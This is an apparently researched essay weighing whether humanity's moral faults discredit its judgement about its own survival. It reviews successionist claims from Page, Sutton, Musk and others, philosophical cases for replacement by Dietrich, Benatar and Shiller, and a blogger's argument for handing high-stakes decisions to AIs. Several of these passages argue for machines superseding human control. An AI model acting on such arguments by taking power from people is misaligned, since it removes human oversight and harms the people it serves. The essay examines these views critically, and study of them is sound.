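# Is human moral judgement reliable enough to decide whether humanity should be preserved?

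## The question and where it comes from

Since the 1980s a number of computer scientists, technology executives and philosophers have argued that intelligent machines will one day take over from humanity, and that people should accept this or even welcome it. Most people find the idea repugnant. One reply is that human beings have made war, kept slaves and driven other species to extinction, often with a clear conscience, so their opinion on whether humanity should continue may deserve little respect. Whether that reply works depends on a question much older than computers, which is how people's moral faults affect the reliability of their moral judgements.

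In one imagined case, engineers learn to build a civilisation of machines that can do science, run industry and govern itself without people. They propose that it should inherit the Earth. Under their plan, births would stop and the last human would die a little over a century later. Nobody would be killed. When the plan becomes public, people protest that the end of humanity would be a loss. A critic replies that a species with humanity's record is not fit to judge that.

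### Three charges and three questions

The critic's reply contains three separate accusations. The first is that human beings behave badly. The second is that they are liable to hold false moral beliefs, which is what "moral fallibility" means. The third is that they are judging their own case, since they are deciding whether their own species should survive.

People confuse these charges because the same episodes serve as evidence for all of them, but each can be true without the others. A man who cheats on his taxes may know that he ought to pay, so his conduct is poor but his judgement is sound. A slaveholder who sincerely believed slavery was just had bad judgement, even if he treated his own children gently. An upright and wise magistrate still should not hear a lawsuit over her own house.

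The critic may have any of three questions in mind: whether the end of humanity would be a loss, whether the successors could make up for any such loss, and who is entitled to decide whether humanity should be preserved.

Humanity's bad conduct bears mainly on whether its disappearance would be a loss. If human beings do great harm on balance, a world without them may lack less than they suppose. But human cruelty does not imply that machines would be kind, so it cannot by itself show that a successor would make up for what was lost. It is also doubtful that bad conduct affects humanity's right to decide, since courts do not take away people's liberty for their neighbours' crimes.

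If people are often wrong about moral matters, their belief that extinction would be a loss gives less support to the claim that it would be. But their unreliability gives no support to the claim that extinction would not be a loss.

The objection that humans would be judging their own case bears most directly on who may decide. A court would deal with this by finding another judge. Here it is hard to see who that would be, because machines able to weigh the question might also stand to gain from the answer.

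### Replacement, handoff, and two things a judge can have

In this report, replacement means a future in which machines take the place of human beings, whether humans die out or someone deliberately chooses not to continue the species. In a handoff, people give machines the most important decisions but may go on living. Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) describes a handoff scenario from a document called "AI 2040", in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy machines that then build a utopia for them. Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, strongly objects to this scenario, but it is not a plan for human extinction. Replacement can also happen without a handoff, since people could keep making every decision themselves and eventually decide to stop having children.

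Successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should welcome its takeover. A successionist may want human beings to disappear, or may only think that their disappearance would be an acceptable loss.

Reliability is how often a judge's verdicts on a given kind of question are correct. It can vary between kinds of question, so someone who is good at noticing unfairness among friends may have no idea what is owed to a pig. Authority is the right to make a decision that binds others. In everyday life, people often have one without the other. A patient has the right to refuse an operation that her surgeon rightly thinks she needs, even though the surgeon is the more reliable judge of her health. If authority over humanity's future works in the same way, a poor moral record could make human opinion less valuable without giving anyone else the right to decide.

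### Moravec's machine descendants

The modern idea of machines as humanity's heirs owes much to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a hostile essay published in The New Atlantis early this century, opens with that passage. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec believed that human genes, after four billion years of competition, had "finally outsmarted themselves", and that people should welcome an age in which "the children of our minds" flourish.

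The complaints that The New Atlantis collects from Moravec and writers like him are about the body and have little to do with morality. The body suffers and dies, and its appetites are never satisfied for long. Moravec resented having "very insistent drives" that took so much effort to appease. The complaint is that human beings are badly built, not that they are wicked or foolish. The essay also attributes to these writers the view that it would be "speciesism" to expect evolution to spare humanity when it has spared so few other species. Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species, and critics use the word to condemn this as a prejudice, by analogy with racism.

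The charge of bad conduct has its own history, much of it unrelated to machines. An essay in Aeon on the fortunes of humanism describes how readers came to see history as a catalogue of greed and violence, so that the future seemed to belong to someone or something else. Commonweal, discussing Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, describes "dark ecologists" who blame humanity for destroying nature and think it incapable of conserving what remains. Some of them welcome human extinction and want no successor, only an Earth without people. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, by contrast, used human immorality as a premise in arguing that we should build better machines and then let humanity go extinct.

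### Page, Musk and the word "speciesist"

The word "speciesism" became familiar in the technology industry through a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0*. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* cites the book by way of a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David Price. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and that he accused Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. Page is also said to have called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "sentimental nonsense", according to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the newsletter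 Obsolete.

All of this is other people's report of what Page said, so the exact words may not be reliable. But it is clear enough that Page was accusing Musk of favouring his own side, not saying that human beings had behaved badly or made many moral mistakes.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of the tech industry, told Price that he meets the same attitude among AI researchers. He said some of them feel that people "can't be trusted on this topic" because a "mind virus" makes them favour people over AI. Landymore also quotes Lanier's estimate that few researchers hold this belief but that those who do hold very influential positions. The estimate is one well-placed observer's impression, and no one has surveyed the researchers.

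Successionists can be accused of partiality too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* traces successionism to the discomfort of people who build a technology they believe is dangerous, and who therefore benefit from any story in which their work makes them heroes. If partiality disqualifies people who want to live, it should also count against people whose careers depend on AI. Neither side's partiality settles who is right, since a belief with a suspicious origin may still be true.

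### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has put the case more fully than Page, and in his own name. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward). In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Obsolete reports that he asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life, and that he said in July 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He also argued for something closer to a handoff in a 2023 discussion, which Rifat summarises in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Sutton held that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

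In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave his argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

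Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented people, is inevitable. All four steps in his argument are predictions, so someone could accept them all and still dread the result. He acknowledged that some of the possible outcomes are bad.

He then gave his reasons for hope. He asked listeners to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". Philosophers would call this an impartial point of view, one that gives no extra weight to one's own group or species. From there he sees a great transition from beings that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings that someone has designed and can therefore redesign. He said that people who think the present state of things is very good will be wary of change, but he thinks it is "pretty bad". He added that humanity "has not had a super good track record", even if it may be the best thing there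 has been so far.

Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also change. Someone living under a bad tsar would still want to know what kind of change was proposed before accepting it. This seems right. A poor track record is a reason to consider alternatives, but it doesn't support any particular one.

Sutton also argued that people should avoid a feeling of "entitlement", the thought that "we are here first", and should ask how much control one species on one planet ought to have over the future. This challenges humanity's authority to decide, and would apply even if humans were morally perfect. But he added that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this very important. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if succession has to be voluntary, people's refusal must count for something, whatever their moral record and however biased they are.

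Sutton's acceptance of extinction is conditional in at least one version. Landymore quotes him as saying that it would be "OK" if humanity were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. In an excerpt of Price's essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton denies that there is anything "sacred about human DNA", and he told Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the light of human understanding could go on "without meat humans". So he thinks something of value would continue, and the dispute with him is largely over whether the successors would carry it. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, replying to Page and Sutton in the same article, called their aim "playing dice with humanity's future" and thought the law should forbid it. Sutton has not softened his view, and the abstract for his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), again presents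 AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, one to embrace "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 people with views of this kind met at the New York Academy of Sciences for an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that they would want it to replace them. The organiser was Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who argues that humanity may not be the best carrier of consciousness and value. Sigal Samuel attended and wrote about it for Vox in May 2026. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The organisers let her in on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted.

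She defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and could become its moral superior, and who therefore consider it wrong to suppress AI or align it with human values. The charge of bad human judgement supports their objection to alignment, because if human values contain serious errors, machines built to share those values would share the errors. But the argument also requires that machines would do better if left alone, and that someone could tell they were doing better.

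The gathering is uncertain evidence of what the industry thinks, because attending did not imply agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. The most extreme remark Samuel records came from an unnamed researcher at a major AI company, who was content for humans not to survive because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Opponents have also organised, with far broader backing. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, is endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, among others.

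### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk, whom Page had accused of excessive loyalty to his species, later wrote a post that many read as a change of sides. In August 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he had hoped that humanity was "not just the biological boot loader" for something greater. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. On 5 October 2026, Musk posted on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reproduces the post with its date, and Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reported it.

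Mother Jones took Musk to mean an AI that "tramples us all" on its way to the stars, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. These are interpretations. Musk did not write that humans should die out, and IBTimes UK noted that he continued to warn of AI's risks. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that later in the month he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that he could not see humans staying in control once digital intelligence vastly exceeded their own, and that he hoped AI would be "nice to us". In that remark he was talking about control, and he assumed that people would still exist. His bootloader image gives humans a temporary role, and their moral record plays no part in it.

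### Whom the label leaves out

The day after Musk's post, Torres (2026) objected to the word "successionism" in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Successionists in the strict sense want new, autonomous machines to displace humanity. Many other people in Silicon Valley reject that and want humans to become something else through radical enhancement, merging with machines or "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer. Torres considers both groups "pro-extinctionist" because in both futures a posthuman species replaces the biological one. Torres fears that if journalists write only about successionism, readers will think the second group is harmless.

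Torres separates creating or becoming a posthuman species from letting that species replace humanity. People who accept the first and reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is untenable in practice because posthumans would find ordinary people useless and expensive to keep. But a prediction about how posthumans would behave cannot show that people who hope for coexistence secretly want extinction. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of Torres's examples, would probably never say in public that humanity should die out.

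The complaint is fairer when applied to the label than to Samuel's reporting. She described transhumanists at the symposium, who want to remake humanity with technology and keep some version of it going, and noted that not everyone there accepted the name "successionist". Sutton doesn't fit neatly into either of Torres's groups. In his account, humanity's successors could be machines or augmented humans, and he told Patel that whether to count them as part of humanity is "our choice". The distinction between the groups matters to the moral argument because someone who thinks humans behave or judge badly could conclude either that they should make way for machines or that they should change themselves.

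## The case that humanity's moral record counts against preserving it

Sutton mentioned humanity's poor track record only in passing, but some philosophers have built their case on it. Eric Dietrich of Binghamton University in New York State first published his argument in 2001. He put it to general readers in *After The Humans Are Gone*, a 2007 article in the magazine Philosophy Now, and developed it in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a chapter of 2011. It has four steps:

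1. People have a duty to become more moral.
2. Evolution limits how moral human beings can become.
3. Engineers could build what is good in humanity into machines and leave out what is bad.
4. So people should build those machines and then let humanity die out.

### The duty to improve

According to Dietrich, a person grows morally by making what he calls the Copernican turn. A child learns that other people have fears, hopes and pains of their own, and concludes that because she matters and they are like her, they matter too. The name refers to Copernicus, who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. Dietrich thinks the turn requires both sympathy and reasoning, and that people are more moral the further they carry it. Whole societies can also carry it further, as slaveholding nations did when they came to see slavery as wrong.

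He says that people have to get better at morality, whereas nobody has to get better at mathematics. People do horrible things to each other and to animals every day. They ought not to, and they can stop only by becoming morally better.

This duty is hard to reconcile with his second step. People cannot have a duty to become better than they can be, so if evolution limits how moral they can become, it also limits the duty. A duty to create other beings who could be more moral is a separate duty that needs its own argument. Dietrich could answer that the purpose of moral improvement was always to harm fewer living things, and that better machines would serve that purpose, but stricter laws and fewer factory farms would serve it too.

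### The evolutionary evidence

Dietrich attributes the ceiling to three evolved human preferences, for kin, for one's own group and for mating. Other animals share these preferences, he says, but only humans know that some of the ways they satisfy them are wrong. He is therefore accusing humans mainly of bad conduct rather than bad judgement. Even if his evolutionary claims are all true, they give little reason to distrust people who think that human extinction would be a loss.

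He also limits the charge to statistically common wrongdoing, such as lying, theft, assault, murder and discrimination. He leaves out Hitler, Pol Pot and the September 11 terrorists because science has no good explanation of such people, although he suspects that evolution could help to explain them. This is a large omission, since genocide is among the first things people think of when they condemn humanity's record. His point about people's preference for their own group might apply to the many ordinary people who take part in a genocide, but he does not make that case.

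Child abuse is his example of the preference for kin. Citing the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, he claims that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. He compares stepfathers to male langur monkeys, which kill the previous male's infants when they take over a troop.

Dietrich presents his "best predictor" claim as settled, but researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. Daly and Wilson reported in 1994 that British stepfathers were over 100 times more likely than biological fathers to beat their young children to death, according to The Conversation's *The Cinderella effect*. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson repeated the study in *Child homicides by stepfathers* (2019), using updated homicide records and population data from three surveys. They found only a small difference once they counted victims up to age 17,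 according to The Tribune. Including older victims cannot by itself refute a claim about young children, but the team also found that young fathers of both kinds are more likely to kill, and that stepfathers are much younger on average. Nobes, Panagiotaki and colleagues had already concluded in *Child Abuse By Stepparents* (2018) that factors such as the father's age, not the lack of a genetic tie, explain the higher rates. Daly defended his position in 2022, and Nobes replied in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the "Cinderella effect"* (2023).

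The comparison with langurs is weaker still, because even researchers who accept the high rates reject it. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* reports that between 1974 and 1990 Canadian stepfathers beat to death the preschool children they lived with at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers. Yet the paper concludes that such killing is "clearly not" an adaptation in humans. It killed fewer than one in 3,000 children at risk each year, and no data suggest that it ever helped the killers leave more descendants. Many of the children had been assaulted for weeks or months before they died, which would be a very inefficient way to carry out an evolved strategy.

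*Paternal Filicide in Sweden* describes a milder evolutionary explanation than Dietrich's, in which parents' love for their own children helps to restrain violence and stepparents may feel less of that love for their stepchildren. If so, evolution left people with less love for children who aren't their own, not with an urge to kill other men's children. The great majority of stepfathers never kill anyone, so they can evidently control whatever tendencies evolution gave them.

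Dietrich uses racism as his example of people's preference for their own group. He traces it to group selection, in which groups whose members cooperate outcompete other groups. This process can produce hostility between groups as well as altruism within them. Which groups a person dislikes, he says, depends on historical accident. If so, however, people may be able to change whom they treat as outsiders. Dietrich himself observes that racial and sexual discrimination were once commonplace and are now widely known to be wrong.

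Dietrich's third example is rape, which he explains as either an adaptation for mating or a by-product of such adaptations. He relies on *A Natural History of Rape* (2000) by Thornhill and Palmer, whose thesis other scientists have strongly disputed. His evidence is that most victims are young women, most offenders are young men, few victims suffer severe and lasting physical injury, and rape occurs in every human society and in many other animals. Even if all this is correct, it does not show which explanation is true. The difference matters because evolution would have selected for an adaptation, whereas a by-product might be only what desire and aggression lead to when nothing restrains them. The fact that rape occurs in every society also does not show that no society can make it rarer. Explaining where a vice came from does not establish the limit on improvement that Dietrich needs to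 show.

### From better machines to no people

Dietrich believes that the mind runs on algorithms, so engineers who understood them could copy the mind and leave out some of the parts that make people behave abominably. He considers humans to be "quasi-moral" machines made of meat, which he takes as proof that such a machine can be built. In the chapter he adds that a machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious, and that once it made the Copernican turn, it would come to feel sympathy for others. But he had earlier said that the turn requires sympathy, so he has not explained how a machine without sympathy would begin the turn.

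Dietrich is more careful about whether art and science would survive. He considers the objection that machines with a purely scientific view of the world would feel no awe, and so would create no art or profound science. They would be good stewards of a dull planet, which he admits would hardly justify ending the human species. He replies that the oldest problems of philosophy, such as the nature of consciousness and free will, would baffle the machines as they baffle people, and that bafflement can turn into wonder. This makes it plausible that the machines would have an inner life worth having, but it doesn't follow that nothing of value would end with humanity.

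If engineers did build machines kinder than people, Dietrich says, humanity's art and science would no longer justify its existence as they used to, because the machines could carry them on. He treats humanity as a means of sustaining valuable things, which people may give up once something else can sustain them better. This conflicts with his own account of morality, in which the Copernican turn is the recognition that others matter because they have hopes and can suffer. People would still have hopes and suffer after kinder machines appeared. The machines' arrival would give people a reason to behave better but no obligation to stop having children, just as petty thieves would have no such obligation if honest people moved to their town.

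The existence of better beings is therefore not enough to support Dietrich's conclusion. He would also have to show that human beings do more harm than good, or that they prevent something better by continuing to exist. David Benatar and Todd May offer arguments for the first claim, and Derek Shiller offers one for the second.

### Benatar on creating new people

The philosopher David Benatar is the best-known defender of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015), he appeals to the suffering that a child will cause, rather than the suffering that the child will undergo, which is the basis of his more familiar argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing,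 vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. Humans are such a species, so people have a presumptive duty not to create more humans. The duty is presumptive because a good enough reason could override it, though Benatar thinks this happens very rarely, if ever.

He mostly defends the claim about harm. He lists the genocides of the twentieth century, including the killings under Pol Pot that Dietrich set aside, and describes how readily people conform and obey, even when doing so hurts others. His largest figures are for animals. People slaughter more than 63 billion land animals a year for food and kill about 103.6 billion aquatic animals. He estimates that an average meat eater will consume at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

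The duty concerns only what people themselves do, and Benatar does not call for killing anyone or preventing others from having children. To make the duty seem less strange, he asks readers to imagine someone breeding a species of animal as destructive as humanity. Most people would condemn the breeder, even if some of the animals were harmless.

One reply is that people also do a great deal of good. Benatar answers that this good would have to outweigh the harm to animals and the environment as well as to other people. He also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those people would not exist if everyone obeyed the duty. But the cruelties that future people would inflict on each other would not occur either, and if those count, it is not obvious why the kindnesses should be left out. Benatar argues elsewhere that preventing suffering is good even when nobody exists to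 enjoy its absence, while missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. That asymmetry could justify the exclusion, but relying on it makes this argument less independent of his other one than it first appears. Most critics of anti-natalism reject the asymmetry.

The argument from harm to animals does not depend on that dispute, but this harm could be remedied without extinction. Someone who expects to raise a vegetarian can expect the child to be responsible for far fewer than 1,690 animal deaths. Benatar replies that parents are in a poor position to know what their children will do. That is reasonable for one family, but if a society stopped factory farming, every child in it would be likely to cause less harm. Other critics give more weight to procreative autonomy, the right to decide whether to have children, because few choices shape a person's life more.

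Dislike of human conduct leads Dietrich to want to save something of humanity in machines, but it leads Benatar to want no successor. The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End* quotes Benatar's 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, in which he asks what is so special about a world that contains moral agents. He thinks the universe would be no poorer without moral agents of any kind.

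### May on whether the good outweighs the harm

The American philosopher Todd May takes the loss more seriously. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* (2018), a New York Times article, he suggested that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. People devastate the lives of other animals through climate change, the spread of the human population and factory farming. But they also bring art, science and a capacity for wonder that most other animals lack.

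May compared the two sides by asking how many human lives it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works. He thought even one innocent life would be too many. He also supposed that rescuers facing a bomb in the Louvre would save the visitors before the paintings. If art is not worth even a few human lives, he reasoned, it cannot be worth the suffering people inflict on animals, unless animals matter vastly less than humans.

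These examples compare only art with lives. Rescuers save the visitors because they value human lives more than paintings, but extinction would mean no more of either. May needed to compare the worth of all future human lives with the suffering of animals, and neither example does that.

May's 2024 book, *Should We Go Extinct?*, gives more reasons in favour of preserving humanity. In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, his summary of the book, he says that for most people happiness outweighs unhappiness over a lifetime, and that human beings can reflect on their lives and shape them. He weighs these points against the roughly 130 million pigs, eight billion chickens and 32 million cows that Americans slaughter every year. He calculates that a typical American eats 65 cows in a lifetime, which looks about ten times too high, because 32 million cows among more than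 330 million people is about a tenth of a cow each per year. The mistake hardly affects his case, since chickens make up nearly all the total.

In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a review of the book in Daily Philosophy, the philosopher Ian James Kidd observes that May's claims about the value of human experience are hazy while the facts about suffering are horribly definite. This makes the two hard to weigh against each other, though a good that is hard to measure may still be very large.

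May's 2018 article assumed that people would go on treating animals as they do. *Against Human Extinction* (Current Affairs, 2018) asked in reply why humanity should not just stop destroying the world. May's book comes closer to this view. In it he calls for less factory farming, help for poor people who rely on cheap meat, and education and opportunities for women, which would slow population growth and so deforestation. He concludes, as Kirkus Reviews (2024) also reports, that the world might be better off without humanity if people do not change. He says that raising the possibility of extinction gives these reforms a moral urgency they might otherwise lack. This version of the case against humanity depends on a forecast of whether people will change. May has some grounds for pessimism, since, as Kidd notes, he believes that people now cause animals more suffering than they did in the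 past.

Kidd also raises the possibility that humanity should stay to repair some of the damage. The blog Delight Springs (2026) makes the same reply to May. People who have wrecked something usually have a duty to repair it, and disappearing does not fulfil that duty. But this reply supports preserving humanity only if people would repair more than they went on to destroy, and Kidd doubts that they have much desire to do the work.

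### Whether humanity can be guilty

May casts humanity as a tragic hero, like Oedipus or King Lear, who does wrong and brings about his own downfall. But Oedipus and Lear are individuals who make decisions, while humanity has no common will and cannot decide anything as a body. Sutton's argument for succession also starts from this point. Some people ran the slave trade and others fought to abolish it. Most people alive today had not been born then, and newborn children have done nothing.

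The people whom slave traders sold and dictators murdered were also part of humanity, so it would be odd to count their suffering against them. Responsibility for present harms is uneven too. Kidd points out that industrial abuse of animals and destruction of nature are most pronounced in the wealthy societies of the Global North. May answers that other countries are moving in the same direction. That is a reason to worry about their future, but it does not make them guilty now.

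All this counts against any suggestion that humanity deserves to end. According to Kidd, May's book says that extinction could be "a proper retribution", an idea the 2018 article had set aside as a separate question. If people stopped having children as retribution, it would mostly punish the wrong people. Culprits who had already died would go unpunished, while the last generation would suffer the hardship of growing old in an emptying world, whatever its members had done.

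This reply doesn't defeat Benatar's argument, which is about expected harm rather than guilt. He can agree that every newborn is innocent and still say that the child will probably cause suffering. Kidd likewise describes philosophical misanthropy as a verdict on humanity's collective moral condition rather than contempt for individuals. But a verdict on how people live together is first of all a reason to change how they live. To conclude that humanity should go extinct, a misanthrope must also show that people can't or won't change.

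### Replacement for the sake of better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller reaches a conclusion close to Dietrich's without relying on human guilt. In his 2017 *Bioethics* paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, he assumes that people will one day be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that leaving out human faults will be comparatively easy.

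Shiller also assumes what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to themselves, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by making future generations far worse off. For example, a society that keeps warming the planet for profit does wrong, even though different people would have been born under a different policy. Shiller finds no good reason to forbid lowering future well-being while treating raising it as optional.

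His final premise is that resources are limited. The land, energy and materials that sustain humans could support artificial creatures with much better lives, so he concludes that people should "engineer the extinction" of humanity. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but not that anyone would have a duty to take part.

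Shiller lists aggression, callousness and cruelty alongside ageing, joint pain and unfulfillable desires, as things that keep human lives from going as well as they could. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that people should replace all animal life on Earth for the same purpose as that they should replace humanity. Animals have committed no crimes, so guilt cannot be what makes a species replaceable in his view. His argument would also apply to morally perfect people if they fell ill and needed farmland.

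He considers the objection that medicine and genetic engineering could improve human beings instead. He replies that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing a body that did not evolve to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He answers those who value humanity for the diversity it adds by saying that artificial creatures could be more varied, and that small human communities could remain. But if such communities remain, humanity does not become extinct, and the only thing left for these critics to object to is a much smaller population.

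The premise that the sacrifice would be small can also be challenged. Many people would regard the end of humanity as a great loss, even if it happened slowly and in comfort. Shiller considers this attachment a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex, but the last generations would still feel the loss. He also overlooks a possible difference when he draws a comparison with climate change. Later generations on a ruined planet might live in misery, whereas ordinary human children usually have lives worth living. Someone could consistently hold that it is wrong to create miserable lives when better ones are possible, but permissible to create good lives that fall short of the best.

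Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have made a different argument based on welfare. They question the claim that extinction caused by AI would destroy nearly all the value of the future. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation behind, but machines that replaced humanity could build their own. If those machines had experiences or preferences that mattered, a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total well-being, would have no reason to prefer a human future simply because it was human. Proponents accept that the deaths of people now alive would be terrible, but they compare the replacement of later generations to the way children ordinarily take over from their parents.

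Critics of the argument reply that children share far more of their parents' values than machines are likely to share with people, and that nobody knows whether machines would have experiences that matter. Its defenders say that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation might contain either more value than a human one or less. If so, the argument is a reason to suspend judgement about which future would be better, but not to seek humanity's replacement. Humanity's past crimes would matter to that comparison only as evidence of what people will do next. Factory farming, for example, would count heavily against a human future if people continued it for centuries or took it to other planets.

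## The case for handing the future to wiser machines

Dietrich and Shiller argued that humanity should make way for better beings. Human error can also support the more modest conclusion that people should give up the most important decisions, whether or not they go on living. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics and animal welfare and was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

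He argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, and that these AIs should think carefully about morality and change their values in response to good arguments. A person could accept one claim without the other. Someone who opposed any handoff might still agree that, if one happened anyway, it would be better to hand decisions to reflective machines than to machines that maximised profit or never moved past the moral opinions of the 21st century.

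### Virtue, intelligence and speed

His first reason is that engineers could build more virtue into machines than evolution gave people. Dietrich drew the same contrast, but he wanted a better population rather than better decision-makers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He says that if Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. This is one user's impression of how models answer questions, and it is little evidence of how they would act if they controlled an army and a treasury.

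His second reason is intelligence. A civilisation with superintelligent machines would face hard practical problems as well as moral ones. It would have to share out the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and it might have to stop small groups from destroying a society spread across many galaxies. His third reason is speed, because rapid technological progress could force decisions faster than any human could make them.

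Only the first of these reasons is about human moral faults, since even a morally perfect species could be too slow. AIs' intelligence and speed also support a much narrower transfer of power. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes one in which AIs deal with the dangers of powerful AI, while humans keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The aim is to preserve option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Distant galaxies would take a very long time to reach, so deciding what to do with them doesn't seem urgent.

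To justify more than this, Bentham's Bulldog has to show that people would decide badly even with time and good advice. He points to the serious moral errors of past societies, but he relies more on people's weak motivation to do what is right. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat. He expects that most people would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a grave moral problem. He also notes that people correct the errors they least mind correcting, so the errors left for machines to point out will be the ones people most want to keep.

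He therefore makes two of the charges against humanity, that people misjudge whose interests count and that they fail to act on the judgements they do reach. He concludes that giving humans a veto over a wiser machine would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But Carlsen and the beginner share the goal of winning, and anyone can see who won. People who reject a machine's plan for the future may disagree with its goals, and no comparable result would show who was right.

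### Six conditions for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog does not propose to hand over power to today's systems. He sets six conditions:

1. **Alignment.** People should have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. It could come from consistently good behaviour when the AIs had a chance to misbehave, or from research into their inner workings.
2. **Philosophical aptitude.** The AIs should want to find moral truths and should sometimes hold moral views that people do not hold.
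3. **No lock-in.** They should stay willing to revise their values and should not make their current ones permanent.
4. **Coherence.** Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current models.
5. **Intelligence.** They should be capable enough for the decisions they receive, and far more capable than humans before they receive most of them.
6. **Testing.** They should first succeed at lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

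The second condition is the hardest to check. He suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. But in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel to the essay, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified.

He also worries that a company or government could build the AIs to serve itself. As one remedy, he would require the leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan before they receive power. That would help against one company's self-interest, but models trained on similar material could make the same mistakes. He would also make an early handoff reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But once machines were far more capable than people, that process would work only if the machines chose to respect it.

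Bentham's Bulldog thinks one promising route to a handoff is to give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. This might not look like a surrender of power, and he too likens it to one generation taking over from the last. Even if decisions improved, the handoff might still wrong the people who lost control.

### Three worlds and the author's guesses

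The case for handing the future to wiser machines rests on a ranking of three possible futures. In an optimal world, someone has arranged everything according to the right values. In a compromise world, the arrangement follows a fair bargain among reasonable moral theories. In an unguided world, nobody aims at any particular values and things turn out much as they do now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a successful handoff would lead to the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and to the compromise world if there are not. He expects the unguided world if there is no handoff.

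He imagines the compromise as a parliament. Suppose that, after ideal reflection, half of humanity would be totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare. Another 30 per cent would hold that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. The remaining 20 per cent would think a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. The AI would then decide as if these groups held seats in those proportions.

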